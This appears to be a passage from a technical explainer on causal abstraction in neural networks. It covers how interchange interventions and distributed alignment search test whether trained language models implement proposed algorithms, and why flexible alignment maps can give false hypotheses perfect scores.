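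*d*(*L*, *H*) = min<sub>τ<sub>*U*</sub></sub> max<sub>*i*, *u*</sub> distance[ τ(*L*(*u*, *i*)), *H*(τ<sub>*U*</sub>(*u*), ω<sub>τ</sub>(*i*)) ]

The minimum picks the most favourable translation of the outside conditions, and the maximum picks the worst case. An exact abstraction has distance zero. Modellers choose how to measure distance between coarse states, since an error that matters to one may not matter to another.

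If the outside conditions have probabilities, one can average the error over them while still taking the worst intervention, or calculate the probability of a large error. The results can differ enormously. For the faulty network, we treat every input from 0 to 9 as equally likely and measure the error in the output.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Largest error for any input and any setting of *h* | 27 |
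| Average error over inputs, for the worst setting of *h* | 22.5 |
| Chance of an error of at least 1, for the worst setting of *h* | 100% |
| Average error when *h* comes from another random input | 0.225 |
| Share of such swaps that give the predicted output | 99% |

The last row is interchange intervention accuracy. It averages over interventions as well as inputs, so it can be 99 percent even if the network is always wrong for one value of *h*. Whether that matters depends on how often the value occurs and how much harm the error does, and the score measures neither.

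*Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (2023) uses the maximum as a robust default and mentions the mean as an alternative. The paper also points out that both can favor uninformative models. In one of its examples, an informative coarse model has an error of about 0.385, while a model with only one possible state has a lower error because it makes no predictions that could be wrong. The reduction of rule 110 to rule 0 succeeds for a similar reason. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) describes exact abstractions as rare in reality and combines the errors over a chosen range of environments and interventions.

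The total error also depends on where the approximation enters. Beckers and colleagues prove that starting from an exact coarse model and changing its predictions by at most α gives a total error of at most α. Approximating the fine model first and then coarse-graining that approximation exactly can give an error many times larger, because a small difference between fine states can become a large one between coarse states. A coarse model that exactly describes a close approximation of a network can therefore describe the network itself poorly.

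### Closure from layer to layer

Causal abstraction and closure coincide in a simple case. Let each layer of a network depend only on the one before, so that *x*<sub>*l*+1</sub> = *f*<sub>*l*</sub>(*x*<sub>*l*</sub>), and let the coarse model have one variable per layer, *Z*<sub>*l*</sub> = τ<sub>*l*</sub>(*x*<sub>*l*</sub>). Closure means that

if τ<sub>*l*</sub>(*x*) = τ<sub>*l*</sub>(*y*), then τ<sub>*l*+1</sub>(*f*<sub>*l*</sub>(*x*)) = τ<sub>*l*+1</sub>(*f*<sub>*l*</sub>(*y*))

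Israeli and Goldenfeld tested cellular automata for the same condition, with time steps in place of layers. The condition holds for all *x* and *y* exactly when the coarse model correctly predicts the effect of setting a whole layer to any value.

To see why, suppose first that closure holds, so *Z*<sub>*l*</sub> determines *Z*<sub>*l*+1</sub> through some function *g*<sub>*l*</sub>. Setting layer *l* to a vector *v* gives the next layer the coarse value *g*<sub>*l*</sub>(τ<sub>*l*</sub>(*v*)), and the coarse model gives the same value when *Z*<sub>*l*</sub> is set to τ<sub>*l*</sub>(*v*). The same argument applies to each later layer, and earlier layers do not change. Conversely, suppose the coarse model predicts every such intervention. If *x* and *y* have the same coarse value, setting the layer to *x* and setting it to *y* correspond to the same coarse intervention. The coarse model gives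 a single result for that intervention, so *x* and *y* must lead to the same coarse value in the next layer.

In *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, Xia and Bareinboim (2025) state the requirement for causal models in general and call it the abstract invariance condition. If two fine-grained values map to the same coarse-grained value, they must have the same coarse-grained effects.

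A small network in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* by Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) meets the condition. It receives two pairs of symbols, coded as 0 or 1, and decides whether the symbols are equal in both pairs or in neither. For the first pair, one neuron computes *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub> and another computes *x*<sub>2</sub> − *x*<sub>1</sub>, with negative results replaced by zero. An equal pair gives (0, 0), and an unequal pair gives (1, 0) or (0, 1). The next layer depends only on the sum of the two neurons' outputs, so (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same effect and the coarse model can merge them.

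This works for the values that such inputs produce, but not for every value an experimenter could set. If *p* and *q* are the sums for the two pairs, the network outputs |*p* − *q*| − 0.99(*p* + *q*), or zero if that is negative, and zero means "alike". Two unequal pairs have *p* = *q* = 1 and correctly give zero. If someone sets the first pair's neurons to (200, 0), they still represent an unequal pair, but the output becomes 0.01, which no longer means "alike".

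However, swapping a whole layer is a weak test of a network like this. Replacing all of a layer's values with those from another input removes all information about the original input, so the network gives its usual output for the other input. Causal abstraction is a strict test mainly because it includes interventions on part of a layer.

If a layer contains two coarse variables, we can replace the activations for one and leave those for the other alone only if the two groups of activations are separate, as in a constructive abstraction. Closure doesn't require separate groups. The two pixel counts could together determine everything a coarse model needs to predict, even though nobody can set them independently.

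If closure held for every possible vector, the coarse model would also make correct predictions for the combinations that only a partial swap can produce. But ordinary runs test closure only on the states that occur. For example, suppose an adding network stores *a* + *b* twice, outputs the sum plus *c* when the copies agree, and outputs 0 when they differ. The first copy and *c* predict the output perfectly on every ordinary run and every whole-layer swap, but replacing only the first copy with a different value makes the network output 0.

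A researcher could keep the hypothesis by assigning both copies to the coarse variable and swapping them together. States in which the copies differ would then have no coarse value, but the definition Geiger, Harding and Icard use allows this. Causal abstraction therefore does not constrain interventions on only part of a group, and which failures count depends on how the researcher chooses the groups.

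### One coarse setting, many fine ones

Exact abstraction requires all fine states that realise the same coarse value to have the same coarse effects. The potential of mean force requires only the equilibrium average to be right, so individual fine states can push the beads in quite different directions.

An intervention on a coarse-grained variable can be ambiguous when its realisations have different effects. Total cholesterol, for example, includes LDL, which raises the risk of heart disease, and HDL, which lowers it. Early experiments changed people's diets to alter their total cholesterol, and some found that a higher total increased heart disease while others found the opposite. Rubenstein and colleagues attribute the conflict to an invalid coarse-graining. Two diets can raise the total by the same amount, one through LDL and the other through HDL, so "raise total cholesterol" has no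 single effect. Similarly, according to *Comparing Causal Frameworks* (2023), merging versions of a medical treatment gives a constructive abstraction as long as they have the same outcomes.

One way to deal with ambiguity is to specify how likely each realisation is. In an example from Xia and Bareinboim's 2025 paper, 90 percent of claims are approved under one cheap insurance plan and 10 percent under another. One company sells the two plans in the ratio 4:1, and a second company sells them in the ratio 1:4. The paper's "projected abstractions" treat "give the customer a cheap plan" as a random choice between the plans. If each company keeps its usual mix, the approval rate is 74 percent at the first company and 26 percent at the second. These predictions are only as accurate as the assumed mix, and they are useless to someone who can pick the plan directly.

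Beckers and colleagues also assign probabilities to the fine realisations, but they average the errors instead of the outcomes. If two equally likely realisations give outputs of 0 and 10, a coarse prediction of 5 matches the average outcome but has an average error of 5. A model that gets every average right can therefore do badly on their measure.

They use temperature as an example. Someone could give a room an average temperature of 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, which would affect the people inside very differently from ordinary heating. The worst-case error of a model that records only the average is therefore large. But a heater with a fan spreads the heat fairly evenly, so the average error over the realisations it produces is small, and someone who knows the heater works this way can safely use the simple description.

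In a network, the experimenter sets the activations directly and has to supply this knowledge in some other way. Interchange interventions supply it by taking the replacement values from real runs. Each group of activations is then limited to values it actually takes, but the layer as a whole may be put in a state that never occurs in a real run. The results apply to that choice of values, just as the averages apply to the companies' usual mix of plans.

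A coarse model can match every probability measured without intervening and still be wrong about the effect of an intervention. *Neural Causal Abstractions* gives the example of a drug taken in two doses. Wealthy patients are more likely to take both, and only wealthy patients benefit. A coarse model that drops wealth and records only whether a patient took both doses can reproduce all the observed statistics of treatment and recovery. Among the treated, the observed recovery rate is 85 percent. If everyone had to take both doses, the rate would be 50 percent, but the coarse model would still predict 85 percent.

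### Groups that do not stay fixed

Fluids are also difficult, because the molecules at any given place keep changing. Density and velocity at that place are good coarse variables, but neither describes a fixed group of molecules. *Examples of Causal Abstraction*, an online list of test cases for a theory of abstraction, calls the derivation of the fluid equations from molecular motion particularly difficult. Which molecules interact depends on where they are, so the causal structure also changes over time.

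A τ-abstraction can describe a fluid by how many molecules are in each region, because τ may use the positions of all the molecules to compute each count. A strong abstraction can't do this, because fixing the count in one region requires placing some molecules inside it and all the others at specific positions outside it, which also fixes the counts in the other regions.

The usual solution is to change the fine variables from particles to fields, so that the fine model records what is present at each location instead of where each molecule is. This loses nothing important if the molecules are identical. Each region is now a fixed group of locations, which makes the grouping possible but does not guarantee closure, since the arrangement within a region may still matter. Language models have a similar problem, because the token that carries a piece of information can be in a different position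 in every prompt.

### Is this what it means to implement a computation?

Philosophers have long asked what it takes for a physical system to carry out a particular computation. An early answer was that the system's states must map onto the computation's states so that the transitions match. Hilary Putnam and John Searle objected that such mappings are far too easy to find. David Chalmers responded that the system must have counterparts to the computation's separate parts and to the causal relations between them.

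Geiger, Harding and Icard use causal abstraction to define implementation. On their account, a system implements a computation if the computation is a constructive abstraction of the system after a translation, which is an invertible change of variables like the one from particles to fields. They allow translations because trained networks tend to spread each variable over many neurons and use each neuron for several variables. The alignment maps that researchers fit to networks are translations in this sense.

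Whether network 2 implements the algorithm depends on which translations are allowed. We can describe its middle layer by *s* = *h*, *r* = *a* + *k* − *h* and *a*, instead of by *h*, *k* and *a*. On every ordinary input, *s* is *a* + *b* and *r* is *c*. The output, *a* + *k*, always equals *s* + *r*, even when the layer is changed directly. In these variables, network 2 implements "add *a* and *b*, then add *c*". On the input (1, 2, 3), setting *s* to 9 while keeping *r* at 3 and *a* at 1 means changing *h* to 9 and *k* to 11, and the output is 12, as the algorithm predicts. But only the change to *k* affects the output, and *h* is used only to determine how far to change *k*. Because the translation is linear, banning nonlinear translations would not exclude it, but allowing only rotations would.

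The main objection to the account is that it makes implementation trivial again. If any translation is allowed, then under mild conditions a network that solves a task implements every algorithm for that task. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept this and keep the definition. They argue that even a contrived translation gives real control over the system, because it specifies an operation on the network for every intervention on the algorithm. They deny only that every implementation is a good explanation. People usually want an explanation that helps them predict what a system will do on new inputs or after more training, and a contrived translation is unlikely to help.

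This reply is consistent, but it makes "the network implements this algorithm" a much weaker claim than most people would assume. If nearly every algorithm counts as implemented, the claim is informative only when the translation comes from a restricted class or also works on cases that weren't used to choose it.

Their account also affects what counts as a mistake. Strictly speaking, the faulty version of network 1 perfectly implements "add *a* and *b*, then add *c* unless the sum is 18, in which case output 0", not "add *a* and *b*, then add *c*". We can call the output 0 an error only if we prefer the simpler description, even though the longer one is more accurate.

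## How is causal abstraction tested on a trained network?

Checking network 1 takes only 19,000 runs because the hypothesis already specifies that *h* holds the first sum. In a trained network, nobody knows in advance where a variable might be, so researchers have to find a location before they can test it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls it "what-then-where" when researchers write down an algorithm first and then search the activations for its variables.

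### One swap, then many

Researchers call the earlier task, comparing two pairs of objects, hierarchical equality. In the natural algorithm for it, *left* records whether the first two objects are equal, *right* records whether the last two are, and the output is true when *left* and *right* have the same value.

The researcher next guesses where each variable is, such as the first eight neurons of a layer for *left* and the other eight for *right*. They then draw two inputs, called the base and the source, and copy the value of *left* from the source to the base.

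| | *left* | *right* | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: A, A, B, C | true | false | false |
| Source: D, E, F, F | false | true | false |
| Base with *left* from the source | false | false | true |

In the network, the same swap overwrites the eight neurons assigned to *left* with their values from the source. The algorithm predicts that the output will be true. Without the swap, a network that solves the task outputs false on both inputs, so its output would not match the prediction if the swap had no effect or only reproduced the output for the source.

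For *n* pairs of a base *b* and a source *s*, the formula for interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is

IIA = (1/*n*) Σ<sub>(*b*, *s*)</sub> [*N*<sub>*b*←*s*</sub> = *H*<sub>*b*←*s*</sub>]

where *N*<sub>*b*←*s*</sub> and *H*<sub>*b*←*s*</sub> are the outputs of the network and the algorithm after the swap. The bracket counts 1 if they are equal and 0 if not.

### The 2021 study of sentence logic

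In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger and colleagues applied this procedure to natural-language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Their sentences combine quantifiers, negation and adjectives. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". They trained two networks on the same examples. BERT, a 12-layer language model, got 88 percent of new examples right, and an LSTM, an older type of network, got 46 percent.

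A known algorithm solves the task by comparing matching phrases and combining the results up a tree. The researchers tested one of the algorithm's variables at a time, such as the logical relation between the two object phrases. Trying every location was impractical, so they considered only the vectors at a few relevant tokens in each layer. They took 1,000 examples that the network answered correctly and ran all one million ordered pairs of these examples for each location.

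They didn't expect every swap to succeed, so they looked for the largest set of examples within which every swap succeeded in both directions. For almost every variable, BERT's set covered a substantial part of the sample, while the LSTM's sets were much smaller. For the relation between the object phrases, the best location was in the fourth layer, at the adjective in the first sentence, although probes had detected the same information at almost every location tested.

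The criterion was harsh because a single failed swap excluded an example from the set. But it was also lenient, since only one pair in the set had to be a case where the swap should change the output, and a network can pass all the other swaps by leaving its output unchanged.

### Rotating the activations

Swapping neurons can miss a variable spread over several of them. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and let *l* and *r* stand for *left* and *right*, with 1 for true and −1 for false. The first neuron holds (*l* − *r*)/√2 and the second holds (*l* + *r*)/√2. The network outputs true when the second value is further from zero than the first. On the base above, *l* = 1 and *r* = −1, so the neurons hold (1.41, 0). On the source, they hold (−1.41, 0).

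| Replaced in the base run | Neurons afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron | (−1.41, 0) | false |
| Second neuron | (1.41, 0) | false |
| Both neurons | (−1.41, 0) | false |
| *l*, after rotation | (0, −1.41) | true |

No choice of neurons gives the predicted output, but rotating the pair of values by 45 degrees turns them into *l* and *r*. We can then replace *l* alone and rotate back.

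Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced a way to find such rotations, called distributed alignment search (DAS). The researcher chooses a layer and fixes how many rotated coordinates each variable gets. If the layer's activations are **h**<sub>*b*</sub> on the base and **h**<sub>*s*</sub> on the source, a swap replaces **h**<sub>*b*</sub> with

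**h**′ = *R*<sup>−1</sup>[**m** ∘ *R***h**<sub>*s*</sub> + (1 − **m**) ∘ *R***h**<sub>*b*</sub>]

Here *R* is the rotation, **m** is a list with a 1 for each coordinate assigned to the variable and a 0 for every other, and ∘ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Training adjusts *R* to minimise

loss(*R*) = −Σ<sub>(*b*, *s*)</sub> ln *p*<sub>*R*</sub>(*y*\*)

where *y*\* is the output that the algorithm gives after its own swap, and *p*<sub>*R*</sub>(*y*\*) is the probability that the network gives to that output after the rotated swap. In the example, *y*\* is true. If the network gives "true" a probability of 0.2, the swap adds 1.61 to the loss, and if training raises the probability to 0.95, it adds only 0.05. The network's own weights stay fixed throughout. The final step is to compute IIA on new swaps that played no part in the training.

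Geiger and colleagues used DAS to test three algorithms against small three-layer networks. The networks and the algorithms all solve the hierarchical equality task perfectly. The table compares the best DAS scores in the first layer with those from a search through groups of neighbouring neurons and from the unrotated alignment closest to the trained one.

| Variables in the algorithm | DAS | Neighbouring neurons | Closest unrotated |
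|---|---|---|---|
| *Left* and *right* | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| *Left* only | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The perfect score came from mapping each variable to eight of the layer's 16 coordinates, which left none unmapped. With two coordinates per variable, IIA was 0.97. In the second layer, no algorithm scored above 0.67, presumably because the network had already begun to combine the two comparisons.

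A second experiment used BERT, trained on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car", with some pairs negated. The algorithm checks whether the first word entails the second and reverses the answer if the sentences are negated. With 256 coordinates each for the entailment and negation variables, IIA in the ninth layer was again 1.00.

These tables report IIA on the training swaps, from the best of three runs, although the researchers also set aside test swaps. Scoring on the training swaps hardly matters for the equality networks, because a rotation of 16 coordinates has only 120 free angles and the researchers trained it on 640,000 swaps. For BERT, a rotation of 768 coordinates has about 295,000 free angles, and they trained it on at most 24,000 swaps, so a score on new swaps would be much better evidence.

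The researchers also tested whether parts of these coordinates carried the identity of individual inputs. In the equality networks, no part of the coordinates for *left* carried the identity of the first object (IIA about 0.50), so the networks had reduced the pair to "equal" or "unequal". In BERT, half of the coordinates for "the first word entails the second" carried the identity of a word, with an IIA of 0.97 or more. These coordinates held a record of the two words, from which later layers could work out the relation, and a perfect IIA had not distinguished this record from a stored relation.

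### Seven billion weights

DAS requires a separate run for each number of coordinates tried. To apply it to Alpaca, Wu and colleagues made the entries of **m** trainable too. These entries start as fractions between 0 and 1 and move towards 0 or 1 during training. The rotation alone has 16.8 million entries. They trained it separately for seven of the layers and for each token from the price onwards, and kept the best of three runs. Where the method succeeded, a variable took up only 5 to 10 percent of the coordinates.

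The most informative tests reuse a trained rotation on new prompts. For the algorithm that checks only the lower bound, a rotation trained with the bounds 5.49 and 8.49 scored 0.94 with those bounds and 0.95 with the bounds 2.51 and 5.51. For the algorithm that checks both bounds, adding irrelevant text before the instruction lowered the score from 0.86 to 0.83. Asking for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no" lowered it by the same amount. With the new answer words, the alignment failed only in the last layers at the final token, where the network is already computing its output word. A rotation that only pushed the output towards "yes" would not have worked with "True".

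### When no single algorithm fits

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, to add three numbers from 1 to 10. DAS could find each number separately in the first four layers, but only the total by layer 11. In between, the partial sum that fitted best was that of the first two numbers, probably because the model processes text from left to right, but no informative algorithm fitted perfectly. The network seemed to be at different stages of the calculation for different inputs.

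The researchers therefore divided the inputs among several algorithms. For example, the combined algorithm might start by adding the first two numbers on some inputs and the last two on others. Inputs that fit none of the candidates go to a trivial algorithm that adds all three numbers in one step. Its IIA is always perfect because it has no intermediate steps to test. The researchers define the strength of a hypothesis as the share of inputs given to the other algorithms, and they measure how strong a hypothesis can be at a required IIA.

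To assign the inputs, they ran the swaps between all pairs of inputs for every candidate algorithm. A greedy procedure then assigned each algorithm as many inputs as possible while keeping its average IIA at or above the required level. On a second task, evaluating short true-or-false expressions, no single algorithm covered more than half of the 64 inputs at an IIA of 1. One combination of algorithms covered 75 percent, and another covered 88 percent.

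Combining algorithms gives a more accurate description, but part of the gain comes from choosing the groups after seeing which swaps succeed. The required IIA also applies only to swaps between inputs in the same group. When the researchers lowered the requirement to 0.8 on the true-or-false task, every candidate covered all the inputs, so the test could not distinguish the candidates at that threshold.

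### Larger models and sharper predictions

The same approach explains how language models look up facts in a list. Given "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", a model can say what Tim loves. Earlier work suggested that the model finds the position of the right clause and reads the answer from it. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) compared this with two alternatives: the model might look for the clause that contains Tim's name, or it might carry a direct pointer to the answer.

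They chose source inputs for which the three mechanisms predict different answers. Suppose the source asks what Ann loves, and its second clause says that Ann loves pie. After a swap into the original run, the positional mechanism predicts "jam" (second in the original list), the name-based mechanism predicts "ale" (what Ann loves in the original), and the pointer mechanism predicts "pie". If the swap has no effect, the answer is still "tea".

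In lists of 20 clauses, position determined the answer near the beginning and end, but accounted for only about 20 percent of the outputs in the middle. A causal model that mixes all three mechanisms matched the network's next-token probabilities with 95 percent agreement. The researchers found the same mixture in nine models with 2 to 72 billion weights.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied even larger models, with up to 405 billion weights. They gave the models stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, and asked what one of the characters believes a container holds. According to their algorithm, the model first determines whether the answer is the first or second drink mentioned, then retrieves the drink's name.

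In one test on Llama-3-70B, the correct answer to the original story was "coffee", its second drink, and the correct answer to the source story was "tea", its first drink. If the swapped vector contains only "the first drink", the model should answer with the original story's first drink, "beer". The model consistently did so when the researchers replaced the vector at the final token in layers 34 to 52. When they replaced it after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases. Neither run would normally produce "beer", so that answer is hard to explain without something like the proposed pointer. The evidence is narrow, though, because each experiment used 80 stories with the same structure, all of which the model had answered correctly.

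Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, used DAS to study how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Just before a processing step in layer 18, swapping either the starting month or the number of months gave an IIA above 0.95. After that step, the IIA for the starting month fell by about 80 points, and the answer appeared in its place.

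This did not show whether the model had stored "February" or the sum 6 + 8 = 14, because both lead to the output "February" in month questions. To distinguish them, the researchers swapped the stored value into ordinary addition prompts. In over 60 percent of cases, the model output the sum, or sometimes the sum plus 100, and it never output a month. Month questions with sums of 3 and 15 produced different numbers, although the answer to both is March. The model therefore adds ordinary numbers first and then converts the sum to a month.

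*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) uses DAS to study how models choose pronouns. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses it to look for grammatical variables that occupy a single rotated coordinate. The second paper replaces IIA with a measure of how far a swap shifts probability from the base's answer to the source's, which also registers shifts too small to change the top answer.

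### What the score leaves unchecked

*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) objects that IIA uses only the output of the algorithm and ignores its variables, their equations and the graph that connects them. Suppose an algorithm computes *P*, then *Q* from *P*, and then the output from *Q*. A swap of *P* should also change *Q*, but IIA can be perfect even if the activations assigned to *Q* don't change as predicted, provided that the output does. A high IIA is therefore not enough to show that the network faithfully implements the causal hypothesis, although *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* interprets it that way. One could check *Q* directly, but this would require another measurement for each swap.

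IIA also covers only activation values from real runs, so it would miss failures like the one at (200, 0) in the small equality network. And it takes the list of relevant variables as given. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes how DAS sets aside leftover coordinates for activity assumed not to affect behaviour. During a swap, those coordinates keep their values from the base. Since the test never changes them separately, it cannot show that the assumption is false.

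### What does an IIA of 85 percent mean?

An interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 85 percent means that 85 of every 100 sampled swaps gave the predicted output. It does not mean that the algorithm explains 85 percent of the computation, or that it is right for 85 percent of inputs. For example, if swaps succeed only when the base and source inputs both belong to a group that the algorithm describes well, that group must contain about 92 percent of inputs to give an IIA of 85 percent.

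The score also depends on how often a swap should change the output. If half of the swaps should, overwriting activations that have no effect scores 50 percent. A score of 85 percent then means that about 70 percent of the swaps that should have changed the output did so, assuming that all the others succeeded. If only a tenth of the swaps should change the output, overwriting irrelevant activations scores 90 percent, so a score of 85 percent is below that baseline.

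Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, show that a location can score fairly high for a variable it does not store. They trained GPT-2 small to output true if two facts hold together or if a third fact holds, with each fact true half the time. DAS found a location in layer 7 that seemed to store the final answer, with an IIA of about 0.78, but it stored only the third fact. The swap gives the wrong output only when the third fact is false in the source and the base and source differ on whether the first two both hold. This happens in 0.5 × 0.375, or about 19 percent, of cases, so a location that stores only the third fact should score about 0.81 when tested as the final answer, close to the observed score.

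Li and colleagues found the mistake by grouping inputs according to which swaps succeed. Swaps worked within each of two groups but often failed between them, and the groups differed in whether the first two facts were both true. Repeating the procedure recovered the whole algorithm. They also applied it to the positional account of list lookup in a model with 2 billion weights. With ten clauses, the account held for the first three and the last but not for the six in between. An average over all positions would hide this pattern.

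High scores within a group need the same scrutiny. When Li and colleagues looked for coordinates in Llama-3.1-8B that represent the language spoken in a city, the overall IIA was 14.3 percent, but it was about 98 percent for swaps between two English-speaking cities or two Spanish-speaking ones. Those swaps should leave the answer unchanged, so their success shows little more than that the swap did no damage. Li and colleagues conclude that the coordinates did not represent language in general.

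The network's own mistakes also tend to lower IIA. Alpaca's accuracy on the price task is 85 percent, so an IIA of 0.86 is about as high as one could expect, although IIA can exceed accuracy because a swap sometimes corrects an error. On 1,000 prompts Alpaca answered wrongly, the two-bound algorithm still predicted 71 percent of the outputs after a swap, which suggests that the same mechanism was at work and narrowly missed the right answer. In a network that never makes mistakes on the task, like those trained on hierarchical equality, an IIA of 0.85 would leave 15 percent of the swaps unexplained.

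Wu and colleagues take a score of 100 percent as proof of a correct causal structure, though perhaps not the only one. This assumes that the sampled swaps represent all the others and that the alignment map is too restricted to make a wrong algorithm fit. Rotations are far less flexible than non-linear maps, but even a search limited to rotations has many possible alignments to try in a large network with random weights.

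## Can a wrong explanation pass the test?

An alignment map that is more flexible than a rotation can give a false hypothesis a perfect score. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under five fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task if the map is unrestricted. Their theorem covers the kind of causal abstraction that researchers test in practice, where every replacement value comes from a run on some input.

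### A map that does the algorithm's work

The task with four shapes, each of one of three kinds, has 81 inputs. Suppose a network solves it, and one of its layers has two neurons whose pair of activations is different for every input. The hypothesis is that this layer stores *left*, which records whether the first two shapes are equal.

We can number the inputs from 1 to 81 and choose an alignment map that sends the activations for input *i* to the coordinates (*i*, *i*). The first coordinate stands for *left*, and the second is unassigned. Either coordinate identifies the input, so we can work out *left* from the first and everything else from the second.

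Suppose we take *left* from input 40 and put it into a run on input 5, so the coordinates become (40, 5). No input has unequal coordinates, so we are free to decide which activations this pair corresponds to. We look up *left* for input 40 and *right* for input 5, work out the algorithm's answer, and choose any unused activations that make the network give that answer. Doing this for all 6,480 mixed pairs gives an IIA of 100 percent. The remaining points can go anywhere, as long as no two end up in the same place.

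The same method works if the hypothesis is that the layer stores the kind of the first shape, or any other intermediate value. The map is a lookup table containing the algorithm's answers, and the network only needs activations that lead to each output. The square commutes, but we learn almost nothing about the fine model, as when rule 110 reduces to rule 0.

The general proof repeats this construction layer by layer, under these assumptions:

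- The possible inputs are countable, which means that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Texts and digital images qualify. Since the real numbers are not countable, there is always room to give every state and every mixture of states its own place.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the networks behind most language models, almost surely have this property when their weights are random, ignoring rounding errors.
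- In every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output by a clear margin. Small changes to that setting then give the same output, which provides an endless supply of activations to choose from.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with one neuron for each variable and at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task, because otherwise it would disagree with the algorithm even when nobody intervenes.

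Only the last assumption concerns what the network has learned, and IIA hardly tests it. When the base and the source are different inputs, the swap produces a mixed state, and the map can send that state to the right output even if the network gets both inputs wrong. A network that fails at the task can therefore have perfect IIA.

### Aligning networks that have learned nothing

Even though such a map provably exists, training might not find it. Sutter and colleagues tested this by running distributed alignment search with a more flexible map, a neural network that can be run exactly in reverse. They started with the hierarchical equality task and a network with three layers of 16 neurons. With rotations, the IIA for the correct algorithms dropped sharply in the third layer, as in the original study. The non-linear map kept it close to 100 percent in every layer, so IIA could no longer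 be used to tell where the network holds the two comparisons. Even when the network had random weights, the most complex map scored over 80 percent in the first layer, compared with about 50 percent for guessing.

The hypothesis about the identity of the first object was an exception, scoring about 50 percent with every type of map. The network had not discarded that information, since no two of 1.28 million random inputs produced the same activations. But the first layer had moved inputs that agree on both comparisons very close together. The closest such inputs were about 0.085 apart before the first layer and 0.0006 apart after it, while the closest inputs that disagree on a comparison went from 0.16 to 0.011. A map therefore has to make extremely fine distinctions to recover the object. When trained on 1,000 examples, the non-linear map reached 99 percent on those same examples, but with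 1.28 million it never got above 55 percent. What the theorem guarantees can thus be unachievable in practice, as Geiger, Harding and Icard also point out.

The second set of experiments used Pythia, a family of open language models. The models read a sentence that introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and then have to complete "Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Sutter and colleagues tried models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights, and found perfect non-linear alignments between the algorithm and all four models when the weights were random. After full training, the two smallest models still could not do the task. The algorithm could be aligned with them anyway, though less accurately than before training.

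The 410-million-weight model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map had a nearly perfect IIA from the start of training to the end. Rotations came close to a perfect IIA only in the fully trained model, and their IIA roughly followed the model's accuracy. The pattern mostly held across five versions of the model trained from different random starts. One version never learned the task, and in another the search found no good alignment, possibly because the map was poorly trained.

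Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. If researchers allow only linear maps, they may miss variables that the network stores non-linearly. If they allow any map, a high score means very little. There is no principled way to choose a restriction between these two extremes.

### Random networks, new inputs and simpler maps

One precaution is to run the same search on a network with random weights. For the non-linear maps on Pythia, this exposes the problem, because the random networks score at least as well as the trained ones. But even if a trained network scores higher than a random one, the hypothesis may still be wrong. Training creates a lot of structure, and a flexible map fitted to that structure can match an algorithm that the network does not follow.

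Sutter and colleagues tested this with a task that compares three pairs of objects and reports whether the second pair is equal along with at least one of the others. One algorithm checks whether the first and second pairs are both equal and whether the second and third pairs are both equal, then reports whether either is true. Another checks whether the second pair is equal and whether the first or third pair is equal, then reports whether both are true. The researchers trained one network to store the first algorithm's intermediate values in its second layer, and another network to store the second algorithm's values there. With rotations, each network's own algorithm scored 100 percent in that layer, while the wrong algorithm scored about 75 percent in the first network and 65 percent in the second. With non-linear maps, the wrong algorithm scored about as well as the right one.

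These scores came from new inputs, so ordinary held-out testing did not catch the wrong algorithm either. The new inputs have to differ from the training inputs in a relevant way. In the main Pythia experiments, the test sentences were new but reused names from the map's training data. When Sutter and colleagues trained and tested the map on separate sets of names, they could no longer align the random network. The trained network still had a perfect score with the non-linear map and a fairly high one with a rotation. This is the most encouraging result for any of the replies, although it covers only one task and one model. It suggests that the trained network represents who is giving to whom in a form that carries over to new names. It does not show that the model uses that representation to choose its answer, since a flexible map can connect information to an output by itself.

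Geiger, Harding and Icard also expect a good explanation to generalise. Suppose a child sees two shapes and two faces and can say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. If the child does this by comparing the items within each pair and then comparing the results, the same procedure should work when arrows replace the faces. The three authors cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped to predict how language models would perform on altered versions of a task, such as one with prices in another currency. An arbitrary lookup table would be unlikely to help with such predictions.

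Another proposal is to penalise complicated maps. The Pythia results give it some support, because the map needed for a perfect score became simpler as the 410-million-weight model learned. A four-layer map worked throughout training except for a dip at step 1,000, while maps with one or two layers worked only later. Researchers could report the best score at each level of complexity. But if a rotation scored 90 percent and a two-layer map scored 99, the scores would not show whether the network stores the variable in a slightly non-linear way or the map itself contributed the last nine points. Sutter and colleagues note that researchers had the same argument about probes. Those researchers tried controlling for memorisation, plotting accuracy against complexity and measuring how many bits it takes to describe a probe, but they never agreed on a solution.

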